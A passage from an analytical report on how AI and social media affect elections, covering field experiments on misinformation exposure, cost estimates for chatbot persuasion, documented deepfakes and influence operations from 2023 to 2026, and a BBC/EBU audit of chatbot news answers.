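Average turnout didn't change, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference was only just statistically significant. In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) confirmed the results using the original data and code. They also found larger effects, including one on average turnout, using a machine-learning method designed to find differences between groups, so the exact size of the effects remains uncertain.

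At these rates, changing turnout is expensive. Acronym spent $4.46 per voter, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. An effect of 0.4 percentage points means one extra voter for every 250 Biden leaners, or about $1,100 per extra voter. This calculation leaves out people who would have voted anyway but switched candidates, because the researchers couldn't observe whom people voted for.

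### Paying people to leave

The most drastic trial paid people to stay off a platform entirely. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison shows the effect of five extra weeks away.

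People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by about 0.1 standard deviations. But they were slightly better at telling true stories from the misinformation then in circulation, by 0.042 standard deviations, and fewer of them believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. This is the closest any of the 2020 trials came to detecting harm from false content. However, the researchers tested many outcomes, some of which would appear to change by chance, and the improvement did not meet the stricter standard they set to account for this. It is also small compared with the gap between people with and without a college degree, which is 0.57 standard deviations.

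Leaving Facebook also stops people from seeing falsehoods there that fact-checkers never caught. This may explain why the improvement, if it is real, appeared in this trial but not in Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues'.

Views about whether elections are free and fair hardly changed, and the trial rules out effects above 0.04 standard deviations. People may therefore have become less likely to believe a particular claim of fraud without trusting elections more. That would fit Altay and Mercier's view that misinformation supplies the specific claims mistrustful people believe but doesn't make them mistrustful.

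| Trial | What changed | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | About 70% less content from untrustworthy sources in the feed, for three months | nearly 16,000 | No effect detected on ten outcomes |
| Allcott and colleagues (advertisements) | No political advertisements for six weeks | 62,831 | No effect detected on attitudes or turnout |
| Allcott and colleagues (leaving) | Five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram | 35,442 | Less knowledge of news; possibly less belief in false claims |
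| Aggarwal and colleagues | Eight months of added advertisements | 1,999,282 | A 0.7-point difference in turnout effects between Biden and Trump leaners |

### Why visitors to false sites hold more false beliefs

Studies without random assignment often find a stronger link. Dahlke and Hancock found that Americans who visited untrustworthy websites around the 2020 election were 17.3% more likely to believe that Joe Biden hadn't won.

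Selection alone could produce a gap of this kind. In a hypothetical group of 200 conservatives, half distrust elections. Of the 100 who distrust elections, 60 visit untrustworthy sites, compared with 20 of the 100 who trust them. Suppose the sites have no influence, and 70% of the distrustful and 30% of the trusting come to believe that the election was stolen, whether or not they visit the sites. Then 48 of the 80 visitors (60%) hold this false belief, compared with 52 of the 120 others (43%), a gap of 17 points.

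If distrust of elections explained the whole gap, comparing people with the same level of distrust would eliminate it, but adjusting for a rough substitute, such as party membership, would leave part of it. Dahlke and Hancock used a machine-learning method to adjust for how likely each person was to visit such sites, and the link shrank to 4.2%. It was 12.6% for conservatives and practically zero for liberals. They argue that differences they couldn't measure are unlikely to explain the direction of these results.

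They also found that the link grew with each visit, as expected if the sites persuade people. But it grew by only 0.035% per visit among conservatives, so 100 visits would add about 3.5%, much less than the 12.6% associated with visiting at all. The first article a person reads may account for most of the persuasion. Or, as in the invented example, the 12.6% may mainly reflect how visitors already differed from other people.

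Other research makes it harder to blame false websites for most of the belief in a stolen election. Jason Reifler and co-authors combined surveys with browsing data and found that most Trump supporters saw little content about fraud of any kind around the 2020 and 2022 elections, but that Trump supporters were less likely than Biden supporters to see articles that challenged the fraud claims with evidence. Some may have heard the claim from politicians or on television and never read a rebuttal, in which case removing false articles wouldn't help much.

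*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined repeated surveys of the same people with records of their online activity during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Greater use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This study isn't an experiment either, but a harmful effect large enough to worry about would probably have shown up in the data.

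### What the null results leave open

Under some conditions, posts in a feed can change what people believe. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) ran 48 field studies, reported in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, in which they used Instagram advertisements to show verified information to people who don't follow the news. They found that the advertisements made people's beliefs more accurate. These people presumably started with less information than most voters in a presidential election, so the result fits the pattern in survey experiments, where messages have more effect on unfamiliar subjects.

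The 2020 trials lasted at most three months, apart from Acronym's campaign. If false posts moved a belief by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, no trial of this size would detect it. If those shifts accumulated, they would total 0.8 standard deviations over ten years, a very large change. We don't know that they would, since most persuasive effects fade. But removing content for a few weeks can't undo beliefs people formed years earlier, so a trial that does this may miss the part of the effect that has lasted.

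Effects on whole communities are even harder to measure. When Meta removes false posts from one person's feed, that person's friends, relatives and elected representatives still see the posts and talk about them. If a rumour reaches both groups in the experiment through conversation, comparing the groups will understate its effect. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that taking everyone off Facebook could also change what news outlets cover.

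Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a similar argument about the people who write the posts. Ranking systems give certain messages more attention, and over time people who post learn which ones and produce more of them. Participants in every group of a trial see the resulting posts, so comparing the groups does not measure this effect. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the trials could miss such an effect, not that the effect is large.

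A trial that measures average effects will also miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose false posts move one person in 1,000 two standard deviations towards accepting political violence. The average then moves by 0.002 standard deviations, about a twentieth of the smallest effect the trial could detect.

Some critics object that the platforms weren't operating normally in 2020. Rizoiu notes in his article for UTS that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures from around early November to reduce the falsehoods shown to all users. One re-analysis estimates that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%.

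The re-analysis concerns the experiment in which some users got a chronological feed instead of Facebook's usual ranked one. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but didn't change their political knowledge or attitudes. If the emergency measures had temporarily reduced the untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, the experiment made Facebook's ranking look better than it normally was, which seriously weakens it as evidence that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

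The objection is less of a problem for the finding about attitudes. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the feeds people had at the time, and the measures would have widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, yet their attitudes didn't diverge. The objection is stronger for Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' trial, because the measures left less false content to remove, although about six of the trial's thirteen weeks came before election day. Allcott and colleagues say they don't know what their own trial of leaving the platforms would have found in another year or outside an election, but that the results are still a guide to the last weeks of prominent national campaigns.

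Conditions have changed a great deal since 2020. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, so the experiments tested a platform that no longer exists. Meta also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in 2025. Without fact-checkers' ratings there are no strikes, so nobody could now repeat Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' trial there. The researchers warn that exposure could increase considerably.

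The trials also removed false content, whereas those who warn about mass production expect AI to add it. Removing three of about 250 posts a day doesn't show what would happen if AI added fifty.

Meta paid for the fieldwork in all of these trials except Acronym's. The study of untrustworthy sources has 30 authors, 12 of whom are current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from Meta for the work and had the final say over the text, but the project's own evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Preregistration makes it hard to hide an inconvenient result, but Meta still decided which experiments were possible.

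### Multiplying views by persuasive effect

When a trial isn't possible, researchers can instead multiply the persuasive effect of content by exposure to it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) did this for 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They predicted each link's effect using survey experiments on people's intention to get vaccinated, which had 18,725 participants in total, along with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning.

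Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. But far fewer people saw the flagged stories, so the unflagged ones did 46 times as much damage in total. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate but misleading reports from mainstream outlets.

The Chicago Tribune reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that officials were investigating. Readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him, although the headline didn't claim that. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, more than 50 million people on Facebook saw the story, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined. Suppose a view of flagged content did three times as much damage as a view of the Tribune's story. The Tribune's story would still have done twice as much damage as all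 the flagged content together (6 ÷ 3).

The method assumes that a view in a busy feed has the same effect as a view in a survey, where people pay attention, and that effects keep adding up as a person sees more stories. It also measures intentions instead of vaccinations. If surveys exaggerate the effect of every story by the same proportion, the estimate of total damage will be too high, but the ratio of 46 will still be right. The ratio is therefore more reliable than the exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content.

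Allen and colleagues' result also suggests another reading of Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' trial. Meta removed posts by sources that fact-checkers had flagged at least twice, but not posts by mainstream outlets such as the Chicago Tribune. If misleading stories in mainstream outlets matter more in politics too, the trial removed the less important part of the misleading content. However, the figure of 46 comes only from vaccine content and may not hold for elections.

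This is mostly reassuring about the mass production of false articles, because an operator who uses AI to publish thousands of them is adding to the kind of story that few people saw. AI would matter more if it helped misleading stories reach the audience of a large newspaper, or if it gave people misleading summaries of true stories.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues applied the same logic to chatbots in 2025. Their first experiment, on immigration, involved 5,198 Americans and used a three-minute video of a teacher as the human advocate. The chatbot and the video each raised support for lower in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately afterward. Five weeks later, the increase was about 5 points for each. It made no difference whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI or claimed to be a person.

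The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer model, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and two further issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The chatbot again did no better. The advertisements were slightly ahead, by 0.06 points on the five-point agreement scale, but there was practically no difference in the share of people who supported each policy.

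To turn these results into costs, Chen and colleagues started from the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. The general formula is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their mind

For video, the researchers assumed a cost of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view. Because people pay less attention in real life than in a survey, they asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one in 2,000 viewers. At 5 cents per view, that comes to $100 per person persuaded.

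For chatbots, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a bot and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that the full 5-point effect would hold, which puts the cost per person persuaded at about $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05). Offering people $1 to talk lowered that figure to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $48.

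The comparison of $48 to $74 with $100 thus assumes that 1% of the video's effect survives outside the survey and 100% of the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues state this openly and call the exercise a rough bound. Applying the same discount to both gives a very different picture:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video | Chatbot, unpaid users found through Meta | Chatbot, paid users on Prolific |
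|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $48 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $4,780 |

A conversation with an unpaid user costs about 74 times as much as a video view, so it has to be at least 74 times as persuasive in practice to be better value. Someone who chooses to answer a chatbot is surely more attentive than someone waiting for a video to end, so the chatbot's effect should probably be discounted less. But at the median expert's 14% for video, a chatbot wouldn't be better value even if it kept its full effect. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that chatbots persuade more cheaply than videos.

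The 5-point effect for video comes from the three-minute film, which is much longer than a typical advertisement, so the $100 estimate may be too low for an ordinary ad. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changes their mind about college tuition, which may not affect how they vote.

Chatbots are also limited by how many people they can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would mean persuading 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the bot. If that rate held, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. That is more than the 21,000 Chen and colleagues expect from a month of YouTube advertising, although the YouTube figure again includes the 1% discount. They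 also suspect that Meta users responded partly because a university was asking.

Some of these inputs have changed since the study, most importantly persuasive power. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points immediately, compared with about 13 in 2025. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the $74 would fall to about $47. Cheaper computing would hardly matter, because nearly all of the $3.68 goes to finding someone willing to talk and only 5 cents goes to computing.

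That cost may have fallen as more people have become used to chatbots. But even if people already use a popular assistant, a campaign still has to bring them to its own bot, unless the company that runs the assistant decides to promote a political view. Chen and colleagues also tested only a single conversation, and a bot that people came to trust over months might persuade them more.

The least certain input is the effect on unpaid users. Chen and colleagues recruited 55 unpaid users but didn't measure whether their opinions changed. Comparing transcripts, they found that paid participants engaged more willingly than people who came through Meta, so the effect measured in the survey is probably larger than the effect on unpaid users.

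This could be tested inexpensively. Researchers could recruit people through advertisements and, once they start talking, randomly assign them to a political or neutral conversation. To detect a 5-point effect, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or some 3,100 conversations in total. At $3.68 each, the conversations would cost less than $12,000, not counting the cost of finding the same people again five weeks later.

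## What was recorded in elections and influence operations

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, the first big round of elections after generative AI reached the public. Journalists, fact-checkers, companies and governments recorded the fakes and hidden campaigns they noticed. Their records show what people did with AI in real elections, which a survey experiment can't. But they rarely include a comparison with similar voters who never saw the fakes, so they are poor evidence of the fakes' effects.

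### Forecasts and counts from 2024

One 2023 forecast predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" in the United States, and that experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

In July 2025, Simon and Altay concluded that the predicted large effects had not appeared. Their evidence consists mostly of counts that other people made during the campaigns:

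| Place | What people counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Fact-checked content | 1.9% |
| United States | Election falsehoods collected by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Meta's platforms | Fact-checked misinformation | under 1% |

The Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election and found 11 in the European and French elections combined. Researchers who searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives found no widespread use of AI to deceive American voters.

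Most of these figures are shares of what fact-checkers chose to examine, and an obscure fake counts as much as one that millions saw. The Indian study is better in this respect because it started from messages that had already gone viral. All the counts probably miss AI-written text, since fact-checkers may recognise a cloned voice but can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote a false post.

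Simon and Altay accept that better data are needed. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in polls or turnout, and that AI can't have influenced people much when campaigns seldom used it. They conclude that strong effects are ruled out but subtle ones are still possible. That is a fair reading of 2024, but the argument from rare use won't hold if campaigns start using AI more often.

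### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections. They asked whether someone had meant to deceive, and what the same content would have cost without AI.

In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. Most often, a campaign was improving its own material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, typed messages and had a copy of his voice read them to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan also put wrong answers from chatbots in this group, so the cases in it were not always harmless. The other 39 cases include four financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

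Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that anyone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. The best-known example is a recorded phone call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. An impersonator could have recorded the same message. One video in WIRED's collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

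This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the fakes people noticed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about mass production, where small savings on each fake add up. At $300 each, 39 fakes would cost about $12,000, which any serious campaign can afford, but 10,000 would cost $3 million. Speed matters as well as price, for example to a hoaxer who has an idea two days before the vote. The sample of 78 cases is also small for a year of elections worldwide. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133, though it starts in September 2023.

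*Generative propaganda* attributes the scarcity of deceptive deepfakes to fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations. For this reason, influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Simon and Altay, put more weight on the cost of reaching people and on weak demand. The difference matters for later elections because fear for one's reputation can fade quickly once rivals use deepfakes without penalty.

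### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to discuss election fraud, including buying votes in Roma villages, with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. According to IPI's *Fake Voices of Europe*, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and one of the country's best-known pro-Kremlin politicians, posted the recording on his Telegram channel on 28 September.

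Šimečka denounced the recording immediately, as did Tódová's newspaper, and the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Schneier explains in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* that the fake was hard to rebut because Slovak rules require politicians and the media to stay silent for 48 hours before the polls open. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only video, so the audio recording didn't break it.

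An AFP fact-checker told The Dial (*How to Deepfake an Election*) that more than 100,000 people had seen the recording on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that it also spread by chain email. It spread on Telegram too, where nobody measured its audience.

All claims about the recording's effect on votes are inferences. Some commentators called this the first election swung by deepfakes after exit polls put Šimečka ahead but Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, won. The recording can't explain why the exit polls differed from the result, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted, and anyone whose vote it had changed would have reported the changed vote. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) gives a more likely reason, that distrustful Fico supporters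 refused to talk to pollsters.

Fico's lead was also probably too large for the recording to have decided which party came first. His party won about 23% of the vote and Šimečka's about 18%, a gap of nearly 150,000 votes. To reverse that order, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people directly from Šimečka to Fico, more than half of the audience of about 130,000 that AFP counted on Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and email would add to that audience. Šimečka may still have lost some votes because of the recording.

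De Nadal and Jančárik emphasise conditions that existed long before the recording. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. These conditions help explain Fico's win without crediting the recording, but they would also have made listeners more likely to believe it. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role by rousing disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because it lacks data.

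AI supplied the voices, but the recording drew attention because of its timing and the politicians who shared it. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that a politician can share a deepfake while claiming to believe it is real, which gives it an audience that an unknown account could not reach.

### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with nearly 23% of the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election. According to the Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election*, the court relied on intelligence assessments that alleged illegal financing and a coordinated foreign operation to make Georgescu more visible on TikTok and other platforms.

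Several sources describe large networks of fake or coordinated accounts:

- One declassified intelligence file counted 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*.
- Prosecutors accuse a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, of helping to finance more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that produced over 2.1 million comments, as VSquare reports.
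- TikTok itself reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

TikTok dates the network to December 2024, after the first round. If that is when the accounts were active, rather than when TikTok found them, they can't have influenced the vote the court annulled.

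None of these figures measures how many people saw the comments or changed their vote. The European Youth Portal's *How Romania's presidential election became plot of cyber thriller* reports that a recount found Georgescu's votes were genuine. The court did not have to estimate how many votes the campaign had moved, because in the reasoning that VSquare quotes, unequal competition between the candidates was enough to annul the result. So although the annulment is evidence that the judges thought the campaign was unfair, it is not evidence that Georgescu won because of TikTok.

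Many Romanians wanted a candidate like Georgescu anyway. When they voted again in May 2025, without him on the ballot, AUR's leader George Simion won about 41% in the first round before losing the second. Anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's support, but it is hard to attribute that many votes to purchased comments.

The best-documented parts of the case are the accounts, comments and money, all of which can be explained without generative AI. The campaign depended on bots to make videos go viral, and campaigns were already using bots widely in 2016, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*. The alleged 2.1 million comments come to about 100 per account, which simple software can post. AI may have written some of them, but Romania is a weak example of what AI can do to an election.

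In September 2025 the general prosecutor attributed the online campaign to Russia, but that doesn't show what effect the campaign had. Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) adds that the annulment itself badly damaged Romanians' trust in the democratic process. The response to an influence operation can therefore do the kind of harm that people fear from the operation. Greater openness might have limited the damage, but the winner of the re-run, Nicușor Dan, missed his own deadline of the end of January 2026 for publishing a detailed explanation.

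### Influence operations that companies caught

AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned for misuse. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists four covert influence operations alongside romance scams and other fraud. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI's cases included a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister.

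Much of the recorded use of AI is office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts, and also to write code for automatic logins, strip links out of text, and polish reports on their own work. Here too, AI saved propagandists labour. Simon and Altay note that American intelligence agencies judged in September 2024 that AI was improving and speeding up foreign operations but not revolutionising them.

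An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 is more worrying. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, writes that the operatives invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some of these outlets were legitimate, and their editors published the copy. Sceptics consider the most important obstacle to be that new fake accounts have no readers. Placing stories in existing news outlets avoids this obstacle, because those outlets already have readers who presumably trust them. Still, the number of people who read the stories is unknown.

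This gap is typical, because an AI company's records contain what customers asked a model to write, not who read it. Platforms have that information. Meta's records of the deceptive networks of 2020 showed that the number of operations or posts is a poor measure of audience size.

The reports also cover only operators who got caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese operator who used more than one AI model, so no single company could see the whole operation. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers leaves no record with any AI company. We don't know whether the undetected operations are more dangerous than the reported ones. They could be, but a campaign that reaches millions of people is also easier to notice.

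### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more openly in 2026. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had made or enhanced at least 164 political ads with AI and spent just under $80 million showing them, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In May, the totals were 33 ads and about $20 million. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the 164 ads. No federal rule requires a notice that an ad uses AI, and 69% of the ads carried none.

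By late October the estimate had passed $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024, according to *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026). *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported more than 200 ads. Even if people looked harder for AI in 2026, that could hardly explain such a large rise. The rise suggests that *Generative propaganda* was right about 2024, and that many campaigns were holding back for fear of the consequences.

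These totals measure what it cost to show the ads, including ads that merely used AI to improve a picture, so they don't measure deception. The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, so they certainly missed some. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports that spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the $80 million identified by September for ads using AI was less than 3% of the total.

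The ads weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, that deepfakes have trouble finding viewers, because a Senate campaign can pay for the audience an anonymous account struggles to reach. Sceptics also expect concern for their reputations to deter established sources from misusing AI, and in 2026 Democrats tried to damage Republicans' reputations over their use of it. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which he walked past television sets showing the AI-made attacks on him and said he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent was bad enough.

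His reply points to a harm that fakes can cause even when nobody believes them. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact (2026) that candidates would have to spend time answering false stories instead of presenting their own message. Talarico's ad did some of both. Another of his ads attacked data centre construction in Texas. AI was a campaign issue as well as a campaign tool, but voters' worry about data centres isn't an effect of AI-made content.

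Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The ads may not have swayed voters, but Talarico's victory can't establish that. Without the ads, he might have won by more, or by less if they backfired.

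OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that deepfake campaign ads "are eroding voter trust". A program wrote that text, and the OECD asks readers not to treat it as its official view. The videos exist, but that doesn't show that trust fell. The number of such entries reflects both how many events occurred and how much attention journalists paid to them.

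### Why results can't reveal small effects

Suppose AI-made ads reduce a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point, from 51.3% to 50.8%. The official count records only the 50.8%. To measure the ads' effect, we would also need to know what her share would have been without them, and polls can't estimate that precisely enough. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points from sampling alone, and the error can be much larger when some voters won't answer, as happened with Slovakia's exit polls.

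Comparing many contests helps less than one might hope. Imagine that researchers predict each result from polls and past votes, and that these predictions typically miss by 4 points. If half of the contests had AI-made ads and half didn't, the rule of thumb for trials gives:

smallest effect they will usually detect ≈ 2.8 × 4 × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of contests in each half. A year's Senate elections provide about 17 per half, so the smallest detectable effect is 3.8 points. Researchers would need about 250 contests in each half to detect a 1-point effect, and about 1,000 to detect a half-point effect. Even with that many contests, the comparison might be misleading, because campaigns choose where to run their ads and may use AI most in the races they expect to be close.

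Election results can therefore be evidence against very large effects, as Simon and Altay say, but they do not reveal effects of one percentage point or less, which could still decide a close race.

Campaigns could measure smaller effects by randomising their own ads. Online advertisers can already choose where an ad appears. A campaign could show an AI-made attack in 1,000 randomly chosen voting precincts and an ordinary ad making the same accusation in 1,000 others. If precincts also differ from their predicted results by about 4 points, the campaign could detect a half-point difference in the official counts. Because both ads make the same accusation, that difference would be the effect of using AI, not of attacking an opponent. Some people would see the ad meant for a neighbouring precinct, which would make the measured difference a little too small.

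Researchers can't randomly expose voters to a real hoax, but pollsters could prepare to measure its effects. If they interviewed 1,000 people a day in the last weeks of a campaign, they could ask whether people had heard a new recording and whether they believed the accusation in it. Comparing the day before it appeared with the day after would detect a rise in belief of about 6 points, such as from 30% to 36%. This would not be precise enough to find a small effect on votes, but it would show whether the first steps of the harm had happened, with people hearing the recording and believing the accusation. In Slovakia, such a survey would also have included people who heard the recording on Telegram or in a forwarded email, whom AFP's figures for Facebook and Instagram leave out.

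## Errors and flattery in everyday chatbot answers

Propagandists and campaigns have to find an audience, which often costs more than producing the message. Everyday assistants such as ChatGPT largely have an audience already. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and those users bring their own questions. The harm from assistants therefore depends mostly on how often they give wrong answers, and on whether the same people would have found better answers elsewhere.

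### How many people ask, and about what

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of people in nine countries. Of those surveyed, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026). Fewer people use chatbots for news: 10% worldwide and 16% of people under 35, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). The figure is higher in the UK, where one in five adults use AI tools to keep up with the news, according to *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

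About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Sixty percent of adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results, so many people who don't use chatbots still get AI answers. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

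Politics is a smaller share of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic expected the first two shares to rise as election day approached. Users of other assistants may ask about different things.

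### Grading answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of AI answers to news questions so far. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers drew the questions from real audience searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and didn't choose them to trip the assistants up.

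Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked each answer's accuracy, sources and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. People usually quote this figure, but it includes problems other than false claims. The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim or no link at all. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20%. Without the misquotations, the counts in the study's appendix give about 17%.

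Gemini came last because of its sources. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, and excluding Gemini would lower the overall figure from 45% to about 34%. But only 14% of its answers contained a significant factual inaccuracy, the lowest rate of the four assistants, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. Bad sources do some harm because they make an answer hard to check, but a reader who never clicks on links would have been slightly better off with Gemini.

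The graders worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants used, and the EBU and BBC want publishers to have more control over that use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use material from the grader's broadcaster where possible. Few users would add this request, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Easier questions may explain part of this improvement. The organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, on which assistants do worst. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the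 2026 World Cup.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), though by then those results described old products. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model in the test, as the free default by October 2025.

### Answers about how to vote

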